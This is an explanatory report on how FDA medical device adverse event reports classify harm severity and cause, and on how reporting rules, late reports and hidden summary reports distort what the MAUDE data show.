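Basic kappa penalizes a disagreement between minor and moderate harm as much as one between no harm and death. Weighted versions penalize small disagreements less, which suits an ordinal scale better. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so values from studies with different mixes are hard to compare. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because two employees of one manufacturer who had learned the same wrong rule about deaths could have a kappa of 1.

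### Finer scales for clinical harm

Hospitals have used more detailed harm scales than the FDA's event type for years. One of the best known comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a group of US health organizations. Its index has nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error |
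| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but caused no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

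This index separates cases that the FDA's event type can group together. The case of the woman whose pump made her drowsy and put her in hospital for two nights would probably be graded F, while a pump that a nurse stopped in time would be graded B or C. Under the FDA's event type, both could be malfunctions.

The order of the most severe categories is debatable. A patient who loses a hand falls under G, while one whose heart stops but who then recovers completely falls under H, which is supposedly more severe.

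Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider (2007), in *Interrater Agreement with a Standard Scheme for Classifying Medication Errors*, tested how consistently people apply the index. They asked 119 users of a national error-reporting system to grade 27 written scenarios. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61, at the bottom of the "substantial" range. Merging the nine categories into six raised it to 0.74. Giving some participants a decision chart or a computer program as well as the index made no clear difference.

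That is fairly direct evidence that adding levels reduces agreement, because the people and the scenarios stayed the same and only the number of categories changed. But it is one study with 27 scenarios, so the margin of error is wide. Agreement in practice could well be lower, because written scenarios are tidier than real reports, which may be missing half the facts.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a shorter scale with five levels: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. It defines the middle levels mainly by how much the injury affects the patient's functioning or quality of life. *The Reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in Rating Patient Safety Events* (Williams, Szekendi and colleagues, 2015) tested two versions of the scale and found only moderate agreement between raters, with kappas of about 0.5.

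Graders agreed less on the shorter scale than on the nine-category index. Different people graded different cases, so the size of the gap means little, but it shows that using fewer levels doesn't guarantee agreement. The wording probably matters too. A grader can look up whether a patient went into hospital, but whether a loss of quality of life is "moderate" or "severe" is a matter of opinion.

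### Coarse or fine grades

Merging levels raises the percentage of cases on which graders agree, because some disagreements disappear. It also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can rise or fall. For example, if two graders use four levels equally often and agree on 60 of 100 cases, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.47. Merging the levels in pairs raises chance agreement to 50%. If 30 of the 40 disagreements were between merged levels, agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.80. If only 10 were, agreement rises to 70% but kappa falls to 0.40.

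A coarser scale therefore helps only when it removes the boundaries that people disagree about. The FDA's event type is about as coarse as a scale can be, and a search on it still misses perhaps one reported death in six. People can tell death from injury, but the label also depends on a judgment about whether the device was involved, and it may be out of date. Removing levels would fix neither problem. Recording the patient's outcome in one field and the suspected link to the device in another would fix the first, and the man with the heart pump could then be recorded as a death with an unknown cause.

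Recording fine grades also has a practical advantage, even if graders disagree about some of them. An analyst can later merge nine levels into three, but would have to go back to every report to split three into nine. Merging works only if each fine level fits entirely inside one coarse level, and if somebody first tests which boundaries cause the disagreements.

The case of the woman with the pump shows why the choice of boundary matters more than the number of levels. One grader might put her in F, because she was confused and spent two nights in hospital. Another might choose D, because the doctors only watched her and she needed no treatment. If an analyst merges A to D into "no harm" and E to I into "harm", the two graders still disagree, now about whether she was harmed at all. The scale would need a rule on whether a few hours of drowsiness and confusion count as harm.

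## How do FDA reports separate device failure from user error?

Under FDA rules, a hospital or company has to report a death or serious injury if the device may have played any part in it, even if the user made a mistake. Neither has to choose between device failure and user error before filing. The manufacturer then investigates and enters what it believes to be the cause in separate codes.

Suppose a nurse means to set an infusion pump to 10 millilitres an hour but types 100. The pump delivers the rate she entered, and the patient nearly dies. The FDA still wants this reported as a serious injury. Investigators can decide later whether the nurse or the keypad was at fault.

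### "Caused or contributed"

The duty to report depends on whether a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. Under 21 CFR 803.3, this includes harm from device failure or malfunction, from poor design, manufacture or labelling, and from user error. A hospital must therefore report a serious injury that may have resulted from a nurse's mistake in using a pump, even if the pump worked.

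The FDA defines user error as a device-related mistake by the person using the device, whether it was the only cause of an event or one of several. The agency wants these mistakes reported because they often reflect problems with the labelling, the user interface or another part of the design. If 40 nurses at 40 hospitals each type an extra zero, the keypad is probably badly designed, but nobody would find out if each hospital attributed its own case to human error and filed no report. The FDA considers reports of user error especially important for devices used outside health care facilities.

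A company must report a patient's serious injury even if the device's label lists that complication. It must also report a death or serious injury that may have resulted from a hospital combining the device with another company's part, even if the label warned that the two were incompatible. But if the device fails to work in that combination, the company doesn't have to report the failure as a malfunction, because the label had ruled the combination out.

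Under section 803.16, a report is "not necessarily an admission" that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event. If every report counted as an admission, companies would have good reason to argue about fault before filing. The rule makes it easier to report early, while the facts are still unclear, but it also means that the existence of a report shows only that somebody had grounds for suspicion.

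The hospital must report what it knows or can learn through reasonable follow-up within its own facility, but it has no duty to investigate the cause further. That duty falls on the manufacturer, although the hospital knows how its staff used the pump.

### From the observed problem to the root cause

The manufacturer enters its results in the IMDRF codes, which keep the observed problem apart from the explanation:

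| Group | Question the code answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, device problem | What problem did people observe with the device? | A070504, premature discharge of battery |
| B, type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate? | B01, testing of the actual or suspected device |
| C, findings | What did the investigation find? | C0201, electrical or electronic component problem |
| D, conclusion | What was the root cause? | D02, component failure |

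In one of IMDRF's examples, doctors remove an implant because its battery ran down too early. The first report has the A code for premature discharge. The manufacturer then finds that a faulty capacitor was draining the battery and adds the C and D codes for a component failure. The A code stays because the battery did run down early, whatever the reason.

IMDRF wants A codes to be "factual and not speculative", and a later report should still show the problems that people observed at the time. This keeps the observations on record even if the manufacturer reaches the wrong conclusion about the cause. If a manufacturer blames users for 50 wheelchairs that seemed to move by themselves, an analyst who doubts that conclusion can still find all 50 under "unintended movement".

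The D codes are deliberately broad. A loose nozzle on one production line gets D03, "cause traced to manufacturing". Most other production faults would get the same code, and the details go in the written account. A manufacturer can also enter several D codes. In another example, a catheter's cage fails to open inside the body because a part has come unstuck. The design was not durable enough for repeated use, so the example has one code for design and another for component failure.

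Two newer codes, C1010 for findings and D19 for conclusions, cover faults in the training or validation of AI, as in the missed pneumonia case. Analysts can use them to distinguish a badly trained model from an ordinary software bug.

The FDA requires at least one conclusion code even if the manufacturer never gets the device back, though that code may be "no conclusion can be drawn". The agency cannot force a hospital to return a device, but it doesn't let the manufacturer close the file just because the device is missing. It expects the manufacturer to look at similar events, the device's history and the manufacturing process instead.

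### A hip, a wheelchair and a defibrillator

Three worked examples in the IMDRF guide show how the codes divide responsibility:

| Case | Observed problem (A) | Finding (C) | Conclusion (D) | Health impact (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken hip stem | A0401, break | C070603, separation problem | D1101, failure to follow instructions | F1905, device revision or replacement |
| Powered wheelchair | A0512, unintended movement | None | D15, cause not established | F11, non-serious injury; F23, unexpected medical intervention |
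| Defibrillator | A25, no apparent adverse event | C1902, device problem excluded | D15, cause not established | F29, death not related to the reported event |

In the first case, a patient with an artificial hip falls during intensive sport, and the stem of the implant breaks. Surgeons replace it. The manufacturer examines the broken stem, checks the production records and finds no manufacturing fault. The instructions rule out heavy labour and sport, so the manufacturer concludes that the patient failed to follow them.

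The codes are useful here because even a reader who rejects the verdict can see that a hip implant broke and that the patient needed another operation. But the evidence for the verdict is weak. Production records can show that the company built the stem as designed, but not that the design was strong enough. It is also unclear from the example whether the patient had ever seen the instructions.

In the wheelchair case, a woman went over a kerb and needed stitches. She said she had been waiting at a red light when the chair began to move into a busy junction by itself. A technician found nothing that would explain the movement, but found that the chair had not been serviced on schedule and that its brakes needed maintenance. The report's conclusion is D15, "cause not established".

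The guide leaves the missed maintenance uncoded because it was "an independent finding" with no direct relation to the root cause. It is hard to be sure of that without knowing the root cause. Worn brakes probably wouldn't make a wheelchair start moving, but they could make it harder to stop. A separate field for possible contributing factors could have recorded the brakes without blaming the woman for the crash. The example also breaks one of the guide's own rules, because it enters D15 in the row for findings and so has no C code.

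In the defibrillator case, the manufacturer reviewed the device's log and confirmed that it had correctly classified each heart signal as unsuitable for a shock. A field representative also tested the device and found that it worked. This evidence clears the device about as fully as any evidence could, and code C1902 records that finding. But the conclusion code is D15, the same as for the wheelchair.

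D15 also appears in the guide's dialysis case, in which air passed a sensor and the manufacturer received neither the device nor its logs. The code can therefore mean that the company found the device was not at fault, examined it without finding an answer, or never examined it. An analyst who searched only the conclusion codes could not tell which of these had happened.

The guide is also inconsistent about people who ignore instructions:

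| What the person did | Conclusion code |
|---|---|
| Played intensive sport with an artificial hip | D1101, failure to follow instructions |
| Forced open an electric scalpel's fuse holder with pointed tools | D1101, failure to follow instructions |
| Put too much weight on a leg with a metal plate, against the surgeon's advice | D1108, reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Used backup batteries for a heart pump after they had expired | D1105, end of life problem |
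| Did not have a wheelchair serviced | No code for the missed service |

The choice between D1101 and D1108 matters because the codes suggest different remedies. "Failure to follow instructions" suggests that the patient was responsible, while "reasonably foreseeable misuse" suggests that the company could have planned for the mistake. The guide may treat the two cases differently because the hip patient went against the manufacturer's instructions and the plate patient went against a surgeon's. But a manufacturer can surely foresee that some people with new hips will play sport.

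Merging the codes would only partly help. An analyst could count D1101, D1105 and D1108 together, since all three belong to the broader group D11. But that count would also include a 15-year-old surgical lamp whose arm broke, apparently from wear, because the guide codes that case partly as D1105.

### The manufacturer picks the cause

The FDA describes the codes for method, result and conclusion as "the manufacturer's perspective of the reported event". The manufacturer usually knows the device best and may have the broken parts to examine, but it may also face a lawsuit. After a pump gives the wrong dose, the manufacturer may have to fix every pump it has sold if it blames the keypad, but it may have little more to do if it concludes that the nurse mistyped the dose.

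The company's conclusion is subject to some checks. The company must summarise its evaluation of a returned device or explain why it did not evaluate the device. If a surgeon thinks the device worked and a colleague thinks it failed, the investigation should consider both opinions. FDA staff can also inspect the company's files. But the company still decides which opinion to accept, and the D code records only that decision.

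The best evidence on what reporters blame comes from surgical robots. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, about 98% of them from manufacturers and distributors. They read a sample of the death and injury reports up to 2012 by hand and sorted them by the cause that the reporter gave:

| Cause given | Deaths (86) | Injuries (410) |
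|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | None listed | 254 (62%) |
| Mistake by surgeon or staff | 6 (7%) | 29 (7%) |
| Risks of surgery, or the patient's history | 53 (62%) | 16 (4%) |
| Other, such as the patient's position or burns near an incision | None listed | 34 (8%) |
| No cause available | 27 (31%) | 77 (19%) |

Reporters blamed the device for most of the injuries but for none of the deaths. Companies may have been more defensive about deaths because they had more to lose. The difference could also reflect how the patients died. At least 64 of the 86 died after the operation, mainly from infection, heavy bleeding or conditions they already had, whereas a broken instrument is more likely to burn someone or prolong the surgery.

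Manufacturers gave staff mistakes as the cause in only 7% of the injury cases, which is evidence against the idea that they routinely blame the user. However, Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that events caused by human error are less likely to reach the database. These figures also don't measure how often the stated cause was correct. To find that out, independent engineers would have to investigate a sample of the same events without seeing the manufacturer's conclusion.

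Many events have more than one cause. In one of the robot reports, an electronic part failed and set off an error that the team could not clear. The staff seem to have had too little training for this, and the surgeon continued with a hand-operated camera instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. A company could truthfully blame either the part or the surgeon. IMDRF lets it enter both, but asks only for "the most appropriate code or codes", so an event reported with one D code may still have had several causes.

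### How the verdict changes the severity record

The severity of a harm should not depend on its root cause, since a broken hip is equally bad whether the patient or the manufacturer was at fault. But the health-impact codes require a confirmed link to the device, and IMDRF tells reporters to remove a code if the investigation finds that the harm was unrelated to the device.

Suppose two patients die while connected to similar pumps from different companies. The first company gets its pump back, finds a fault that caused an overdose, and enters F02, the health-impact code for death. The second never recovers its pump and cannot establish what happened, so if it follows the guide strictly, it leaves F02 out. An analyst who compared the two pumps by health-impact code would then favor the second company because its investigation found less.

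The examples suggest that IMDRF doesn't mean the rule quite so strictly. The wheelchair user's injuries have codes even though nobody established why the chair moved, and the hip patient's operation has a code even though the patient was at fault, according to the guide. The codes describe what happened to the person as a result of "the incident or use of the device". On that reading, the woman's injuries count because she fell out of the wheelchair, whether or not anyone proves that the chair was faulty.

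This works for falls and cuts, where the link to the device is obvious. It works much less well when a very ill patient dies hours after a pump alarm, because people disagree about whether the death is linked to the device. F29 covers a death that the manufacturer has concluded was unrelated, but no health-impact code clearly fits a death that may or may not be related. The event type is safer in such cases because it requires only a possible link.

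### Harmless mistakes and harmless malfunctions

The FDA treats user error the same as device failure only when someone dies or is seriously injured. Under its guidance, a manufacturer need not report an event caused solely by user error, with no other performance issue, if no device-related death or serious injury occurred. The manufacturer should keep the details in its complaint files, which FDA inspectors can read but the public cannot search.

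Manufacturers need not report a user error that harms no one, but this exemption does not cover malfunctions. Suppose two infusion pumps run at 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10, and a nurse stops each one within seconds, before the patient is harmed. If a software fault changed the rate on the first pump, the manufacturer must report a malfunction, because a repeat could kill someone. If another nurse typed the wrong number into the second pump, the manufacturer need not report anything, even though both patients were in the same danger.

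The FDA's guidance has a similar pair of examples about delayed surgery. If the team sets up a device of the wrong size and the patient stays stable while they fetch the right one, the event is not reportable. If a suture breaks and causes the same delay, the event may be reportable as a malfunction.

There are sensible reasons to exempt harmless user errors from reporting. People make them with medical devices all the time, and reporting every one would make serious events harder to find. A software fault in one pump is also likely to exist in others of the same model, while a single typing mistake may reveal nothing about the pump. But the FDA collects reports of user error because they can expose bad design, and a near miss can do that as well as an injury can. If a confusing keypad meets all its specifications, the company can reasonably say that it did not malfunction, so a near miss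 it causes may go unreported.

The exemption also distorts any comparison between the two causes. Suppose that a pump model has 100 software faults and 100 typing mistakes in a year, and that each cause seriously injures 10 patients. The company must report all 100 software faults but only the 10 typing mistakes that hurt someone:

| | Events | Serious injuries | Required reports | Share of reports with an injury |
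|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Typing mistakes | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The two causes were equally common and equally dangerous, but a reader of the database would conclude that typing mistakes were rare and ten times as likely as the other cause to injure someone.

### Device problems and use problems in AI devices

This distortion matters for the best-known study of what caused the problems in AI device reports. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and Coiera (2023) examined 266 events reported to MAUDE between 2015 and October 2021 that involved machine-learning devices. They read each report and decided whether the problem lay in the device or in how someone had used it, rather than relying on the manufacturer's code.

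About 93% of the events involved device problems and 7% involved use problems, but the use problems were about four times as likely to harm someone. Overall, 16% of the events caused harm, and another 66% were hazards that could have caused it. These percentages imply that roughly 10 of the 19 or so use problems harmed someone, compared with a little over 30 of the 247 device problems. Device problems therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the harmful events.

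Macquarie University's announcement of the study, *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, describes a use problem with home heart monitors. People having a heart attack saw "normal sinus rhythm" on the monitor, and some delayed seeking medical care. The monitors could not detect heart attacks and were not intended to. They had arguably worked as designed, but a person with chest pain could easily take "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong. This counts as user error under the FDA's definition, though clearer wording on the screen might have prevented it.

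The fourfold difference is probably too large an estimate of how dangerous use problems are. Manufacturers had to report harmless malfunctions if they could have been serious, but they didn't have to report harmless user errors, so the use problems in MAUDE were more likely to have hurt someone. Nobody can tell from the public data how much of the difference this explains. There were also few use problems, and the newest reports date from 2021. Lyell and colleagues' finding is good evidence that misuse of AI devices can seriously harm people, but weak evidence of how often it does.

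Later work has found it harder to separate device failure from user error. Babic and colleagues found that many reports about a blood glucose monitor had the event type "malfunction" although the written account attributed the problem to user error. Counting every malfunction report as a device failure would therefore overstate how often the device was at fault. Babic and colleagues also point out that a death caused by an AI device may not be due to its AI component.

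Reports on devices that use AI often contain too little information to tell whether the AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 such reports. The reviewers judged 108 (25.2%) to be potentially related to the AI, while another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. An outside reader could not have checked whether the AI contributed in those 148 cases, whatever cause codes the reports used.

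Readers also have little information for judging whether a company should have foreseen a mistake. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers reported potential health risks for only 42 of 691 AI devices, and user error was among the risks for 30 of them. For the 661 devices with no reported risk of user error, a reader would have trouble telling a failure to follow instructions from a misuse that the company had expected.

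## How much device harm goes unreported, and what does the FDA do about it?

Nobody knows what share of device harm goes unreported today. The best-known figure, that fewer than 1 in 100 device problems in hospitals reach the FDA, comes from a survey covering 1984, when reporting was voluntary for almost all of the year. Later reviews found missing reports, late reports and millions that the public could not see, but none seems to have measured the unreported share in the same way again.

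### The survey behind the 1% figure

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the survey in *Medical Devices* (1986). Its staff chose ten types of device, including infusion pumps, that experts thought especially likely to cause problems. They asked people at a national sample of community hospitals to describe one significant problem with a device and say whom they had told about it. They then contacted each organization the hospital had told, and whoever that organization had told, until they reached the FDA or found no further reports.

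In *Medical Devices*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, GAO study director Chelimsky (1987) estimated the number of device problems at 1,175, give or take 115. Hospitals had reported 51% of them to someone outside the hospital. GAO found only 12% of the incidents in the manufacturers' central files and less than 1% in the FDA's.

Most of the underreporting happened because hospitals reported problems informally. They made 83% of their outside reports by word of mouth, often to a sales representative or a regional office that may never have passed them on. More than half of the hospital staff didn't know they could report to the FDA.

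About 9% of the 1,175 problems had injured a patient. Hospitals were less likely to report these than the harmless ones, and they did not report the one death in the survey. The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin, because only about 100 problems caused an injury. Hospitals were also more likely to report a fault they blamed on the manufacturer than a mistake by their own staff.

The 1% figure is a poor guide to current reporting. It covers ten devices that GAO picked because they were troublesome, and one problem per hospital, chosen by that hospital's staff. Manufacturers didn't have to report until December 1984, and hospitals didn't have to until the 1990s.

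### Later reviews

After manufacturers became legally required to report problems, the number of reports the FDA received rose from about 2,500 a year to about 18,000, according to GAO's follow-up review of the reporting rule. But GAO (1989) also found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in a given year. GAO could not determine how many of the others were breaking the rule, and some presumably had nothing to report.

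Companies could fail to report even deaths. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990) examined one manufacturer's complaint files on a home apnea monitor, which sounds an alarm when a sleeping person stops breathing. The company had recorded 82 complaints in six years, and in 70 of them the customer had returned the monitor because the patient had died. Somebody should have investigated those deaths, even though a family might return a monitor that had worked properly. GAO gave the case the subtitle "Underreporting of Serious Problems".

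Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. To check whether they complied, GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compared the deaths that hospitals and other user facilities reported with those that manufacturers reported. Manufacturers had told the FDA about roughly 5,000 deaths between fiscal years 1992 and 1995 that the facilities had not reported, although GAO said only that the law "may" have required the facilities to report them. This method misses any death that neither the facility nor the manufacturer reported.

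The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reviewed the system again in 2009. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reported that hospitals and nursing homes were late with 39% of the reports they sent to the FDA in 2007. Manufacturers were late with 31% of their urgent five-day reports, though there were only 54 of those. Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient* notes that the inspector general did not try to calculate how many events went unreported.

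The newest evidence is *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which pools surveys of several thousand health professionals about their own reporting habits. About 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, and about 17% had ever reported one. The share of events reported could be much lower than 38%, the ratio of those two figures, because a nurse who saw ten events and reported one would count as someone who reports. Results also varied widely between surveys.

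The FDA now probably learns of far more than 1% of serious harm, since it receives over two million reports a year. But people also use many more devices than they did in 1984, and no one has the figures to work out how much the share has improved. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) cites a count of 1.7 million injuries and 83,000 deaths over ten years, but that count includes only events already in the FDA's data, so it can't be used to estimate how many went unreported.

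### Late reports

Some harm is missing from the database only for a while. In March 2025 *The BMJ* published a study by Everhart and colleagues that compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They examined 4,432,548 manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

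| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.5% of the total, were demonstrably late. The share is 16% if reports without a usable date are excluded. The journal's announcement says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes the undated reports, which might have been late or on time. The headline of Schneider (2025), *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, also combines the late and undated reports.

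Manufacturers were late with 7.4% of death reports, 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports. Deaths will therefore be slightly overrepresented in last month's data until the slower reports arrive. Lateness varied more by type of device than by severity. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones.

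More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, out of 3,028 manufacturers and more than 88,000 devices. According to MedTech Dive, the devices with the most late reports included BD's infusion pumps, Abbott's and Dexcom's glucose monitors, and Medtronic's insulin pumps. BD said that after an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed two million service records dating from 2018 and found events that it should have reported. It said its late reports came from this review, not from delayed customer complaints.

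BD's explanation is plausible, but the reports were still late, since a company's own repair records presumably start the 30-day deadline too. However, a company that searches its old files and reports what it finds will look worse in this study than one that never searches, because Everhart and colleagues could not count events that nobody reported. They also had to trust the dates that manufacturers supplied.

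### Reports that the public could not see

From 1997 to 2019, manufacturers could ask the FDA for an exemption that let them report events involving a well-known risk of a particular device in quarterly summaries instead of filing a report on each one. The agency granted 108 of these exemptions under what it called alternative summary reporting. Jeff Shuren, then head of its device centre, explained in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that this freed his staff to look for new and less familiar dangers.

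The summaries did not go into MAUDE. Few people outside the agency knew they existed until March 2019, when an investigation by Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, revealed that companies had filed at least 1.1 million of them since 2016. Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, were the clearest case. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions in the internal database for 2016, while the public one disclosed fewer than 100 injuries or malfunctions that year. The reporters also spoke to a surgeon who had surveyed leading colleagues after seeing a stapler fail. More than two-thirds had had a stapler malfunction or knew someone who had, though he would have concluded from MAUDE that the problem was rare.

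The FDA ended the programme in June 2019, revoked the last 13 exemptions and published the old files. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million incidents in them, including 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants. The FDA had received reports of these incidents, but doctors, patients and researchers had been drawing conclusions from a database that lacked them.

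The missing reports also made devices look less harmful than they were. In the first nine months of 2018, the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports in summary form, according to RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting*, so four-fifths of those events were injuries. From 2017, companies also had to file a public "companion report" that gave the total number of events, but anyone who counted records in MAUDE would have missed nearly all of them.

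The summaries were not supposed to include deaths, except for some sudden deaths in people who had had certain heart valves for at least five years. The reporters found 176 deaths in the files, and 59 of them did not fit the exception. Only eight of those 59 appeared to have a later correction.

The old files had one feature that would improve MAUDE. Besides "death", "serious injury" and "malfunction", the FDA provided event types for a malfunction or serious injury "where a patient death was reported". A manufacturer could therefore record that a patient had died without asserting that the device was involved. With such a label, a search for deaths would find the report about the man with the heart pump even if his manufacturer called the event a malfunction.

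The successor programme, the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, began in 2018 and covers only malfunctions. Each quarter, a participating company files one summary for each combination of brand, model and problem, and states how many malfunctions it covers. Companies must still report each death and serious injury individually. The summaries are public, which removes the main objection to the old scheme. In 2019 about 87% of device types were eligible.

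But the new programme can also distort the data in the other direction, by making deaths look more common than they are. Suppose a pump is involved in two deaths and 156 identical malfunctions in one quarter. MAUDE may then hold three records, one for each death and one for all the malfunctions. An analyst has to add up the event counts inside the records to see that deaths were about 1% of the total. The study that found an undercount of nearly 12,000 events showed that those counts are sometimes wrong.

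### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports about a device depends on three quantities:

reports = number of uses × chance of harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm

A reader usually wants to know the chance of harm per use, but a MAUDE report count is the product of that chance, the number of uses, and the share of harm that gets reported. Suppose one pump has 100 reports and another has 50. If hospitals used the first a million times and the second 100,000 times, and reported the same share of harm from each, the second was five times as dangerous. If hospitals used both equally often but reported twice the share of harm from the first, the two were equally dangerous.

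Often nobody outside the company knows how often a device is used. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that shields healthy tissue during radiotherapy, had to rely on yearly sales figures from the manufacturer. Glucose meters had more incidents than any other device in the summary files, but the FDA pointed out that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and most of them rely on a meter several times a day. The meters' 2.4 million reports over 20 years may therefore represent a very low rate.

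The chance that someone reports an event also changes over time. The FDA warns that counts can rise after a public warning or news coverage, or when a company changes its internal procedures, even if the device has not become more dangerous. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, a study of magnetic rods that surgeons implant to straighten children's spines, found that 132 of the 319 reports for 2020 arrived in April. The manufacturer had issued safety notices in February and April, and the pandemic had just begun. The researchers could not tell which of these, if either, explained the peak. They also couldn't check whether the failures had happened in April, because most of the reports lacked the date of the event.

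Duplicate records add further error. An analyst can remove many of them by matching dates and device details, but matching cannot show how many times a device was used. The new platform, AEMS, also lacks this number. Its users must accept a disclaimer, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, that they cannot determine the true incidence of an event from the reports alone.

### The same harm with two severity profiles

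Analysts who can't calculate rates sometimes compare proportions instead, such as the share of each sector's reports that involve a death. This doesn't require knowing how often people use each device, but it works only if people are equally likely to report every grade of harm.

In a hypothetical example, two sectors each have 10 deaths, 100 serious injuries and 1,000 malfunctions in a year. In sector A, people report 80% of deaths, 20% of serious injuries and 2% of malfunctions. In sector B, they report half of each.

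| | Actual events in each sector | Reports in sector A | Reports in sector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 (0.9%) | 8 (17%) | 5 (0.9%) |
| Serious injuries | 100 (9%) | 20 (42%) | 50 (9%) |
| Malfunctions | 1,000 (90%) | 20 (42%) | 500 (90%) |
| Total | 1,110 | 48 | 555 |

The two sectors had exactly the same harm, but a reader would wrongly conclude from the proportions that events in sector A were about 18 times as likely to be fatal, or from the totals that sector B had more than 11 times as many problems.

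The error comes from events that have no record to grade, so no severity scale can fix it. Every grade in the table is already correct. The editors could replace the three levels with nine, train everyone to apply them perfectly and reach a kappa of 1, and the result would be the same.

Anyone who knows the reporting rate for each grade can correct the figures. Dividing sector A's 8 deaths by 0.8, its 20 injuries by 0.2 and its 20 malfunctions by 0.02 gives the original 10, 100 and 1,000. But when a rate is low, a small error in it changes the result a lot. If the true rate for malfunctions were 1% instead of 2%, the 20 reports would represent 2,000 events, and if it were 4%, they would represent 500. Someone would have to measure these rates independently, and separately for each sector.

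The direction of the error is also uncertain. In the sector A example, people report deaths most reliably, but GAO found that hospitals in the 1980s were less likely to report a problem if it had injured someone. If sector A instead reported 40% of its deaths and injuries and 60% of its malfunctions, it would have 4, 40 and 600 reports. Deaths would make up 0.6% of these reports, so the sector would look safer than it was.

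Real data can differ at least as much as the invented sectors. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* uses categories that match those in MAUDE:

| | Israel, 2022 | US manufacturer reports, September 2019 to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Injuries | 87.1% | 35.0% |
| Malfunctions | 10.3% | 64.7% |

Differences in who reports, and in which events they think worth reporting, are a much more likely explanation for the eightfold gap than devices being deadlier in Israel, although the data can't establish this. The comparison does show that two countries can use the same severity labels and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

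### Legal duties and voluntary reports

The strongest evidence that legal duties increase reporting is the sevenfold rise in reports after manufacturers became subject to one. The effect of the duty that a 1990 law placed on hospitals is harder to judge. Manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in the four years after the law as in the four years before, and some of these may have been sent because a hospital had notified the company. GAO could not tell how many, because the FDA did not then require manufacturers to name the source. Hospitals sent far fewer reports than the FDA had expected.

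Requiring several parties to report has a second benefit, because one party's reports can reveal what another failed to report. This is how GAO found the 5,000 missing deaths. The check is weaker now that manufacturers file nearly all the reports. GAO had wanted distributors to report too, because they often didn't pass messages on. Distributors had to report in the mid-1990s but now only have to keep records.

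More reports can also overwhelm the people who read them. In the 1990s the FDA gave priority to deaths and serious injuries, and almost 50,000 malfunction reports waited nearly two years for processing. Malfunction reports are supposed to give warning before anyone is hurt, so a delay that long removes most of their value.

Voluntary reports from patients and clinicians are a useful check because they don't depend on a company's judgment, but there are very few of them. Manufacturers submitted 99% of the reports on the magnetic spinal rods. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* describes a survey of US physicians in which 67% said they would probably report a harmful event to the FDA, but only 49% thought the average colleague would. The second figure is probably more accurate, since people tend to overrate themselves. The most common reasons physicians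 gave for not reporting events themselves were not knowing how and not having time, each cited by 68%. A simpler form might help with both, but it would not help the 55% who said they might not know they should report.

### Inspections and warning letters

An inspection can uncover old events, as with BD's two million service records. Inspectors can also start from harm that is already public and look for the missing report. The FDA did this at 17 hospitals where two devices had harmed patients but no matching report existed, according to a law firm's account, *FDA Investigation Finds Underreporting of Medical Device Problems*. The agency found that the hospitals had not trained their staff properly in the reporting rules. Because it chose hospitals that it already suspected, the result can't be used to estimate how common the failure is.

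The FDA can follow up with warning letters and, in some cases, fines. But the inspector general's office concluded in the 2009 review that the agency "rarely acts" on late reports, according to Becker's Spine Review's *HHS Report Criticizes Oversight of Device Safety by FDA Device Center*. RAPS's *Government Report Details FDA's Progress, Failures* describes a later follow-up, in which the office found that the FDA still had not shown that it was reducing late reporting or under-reporting.

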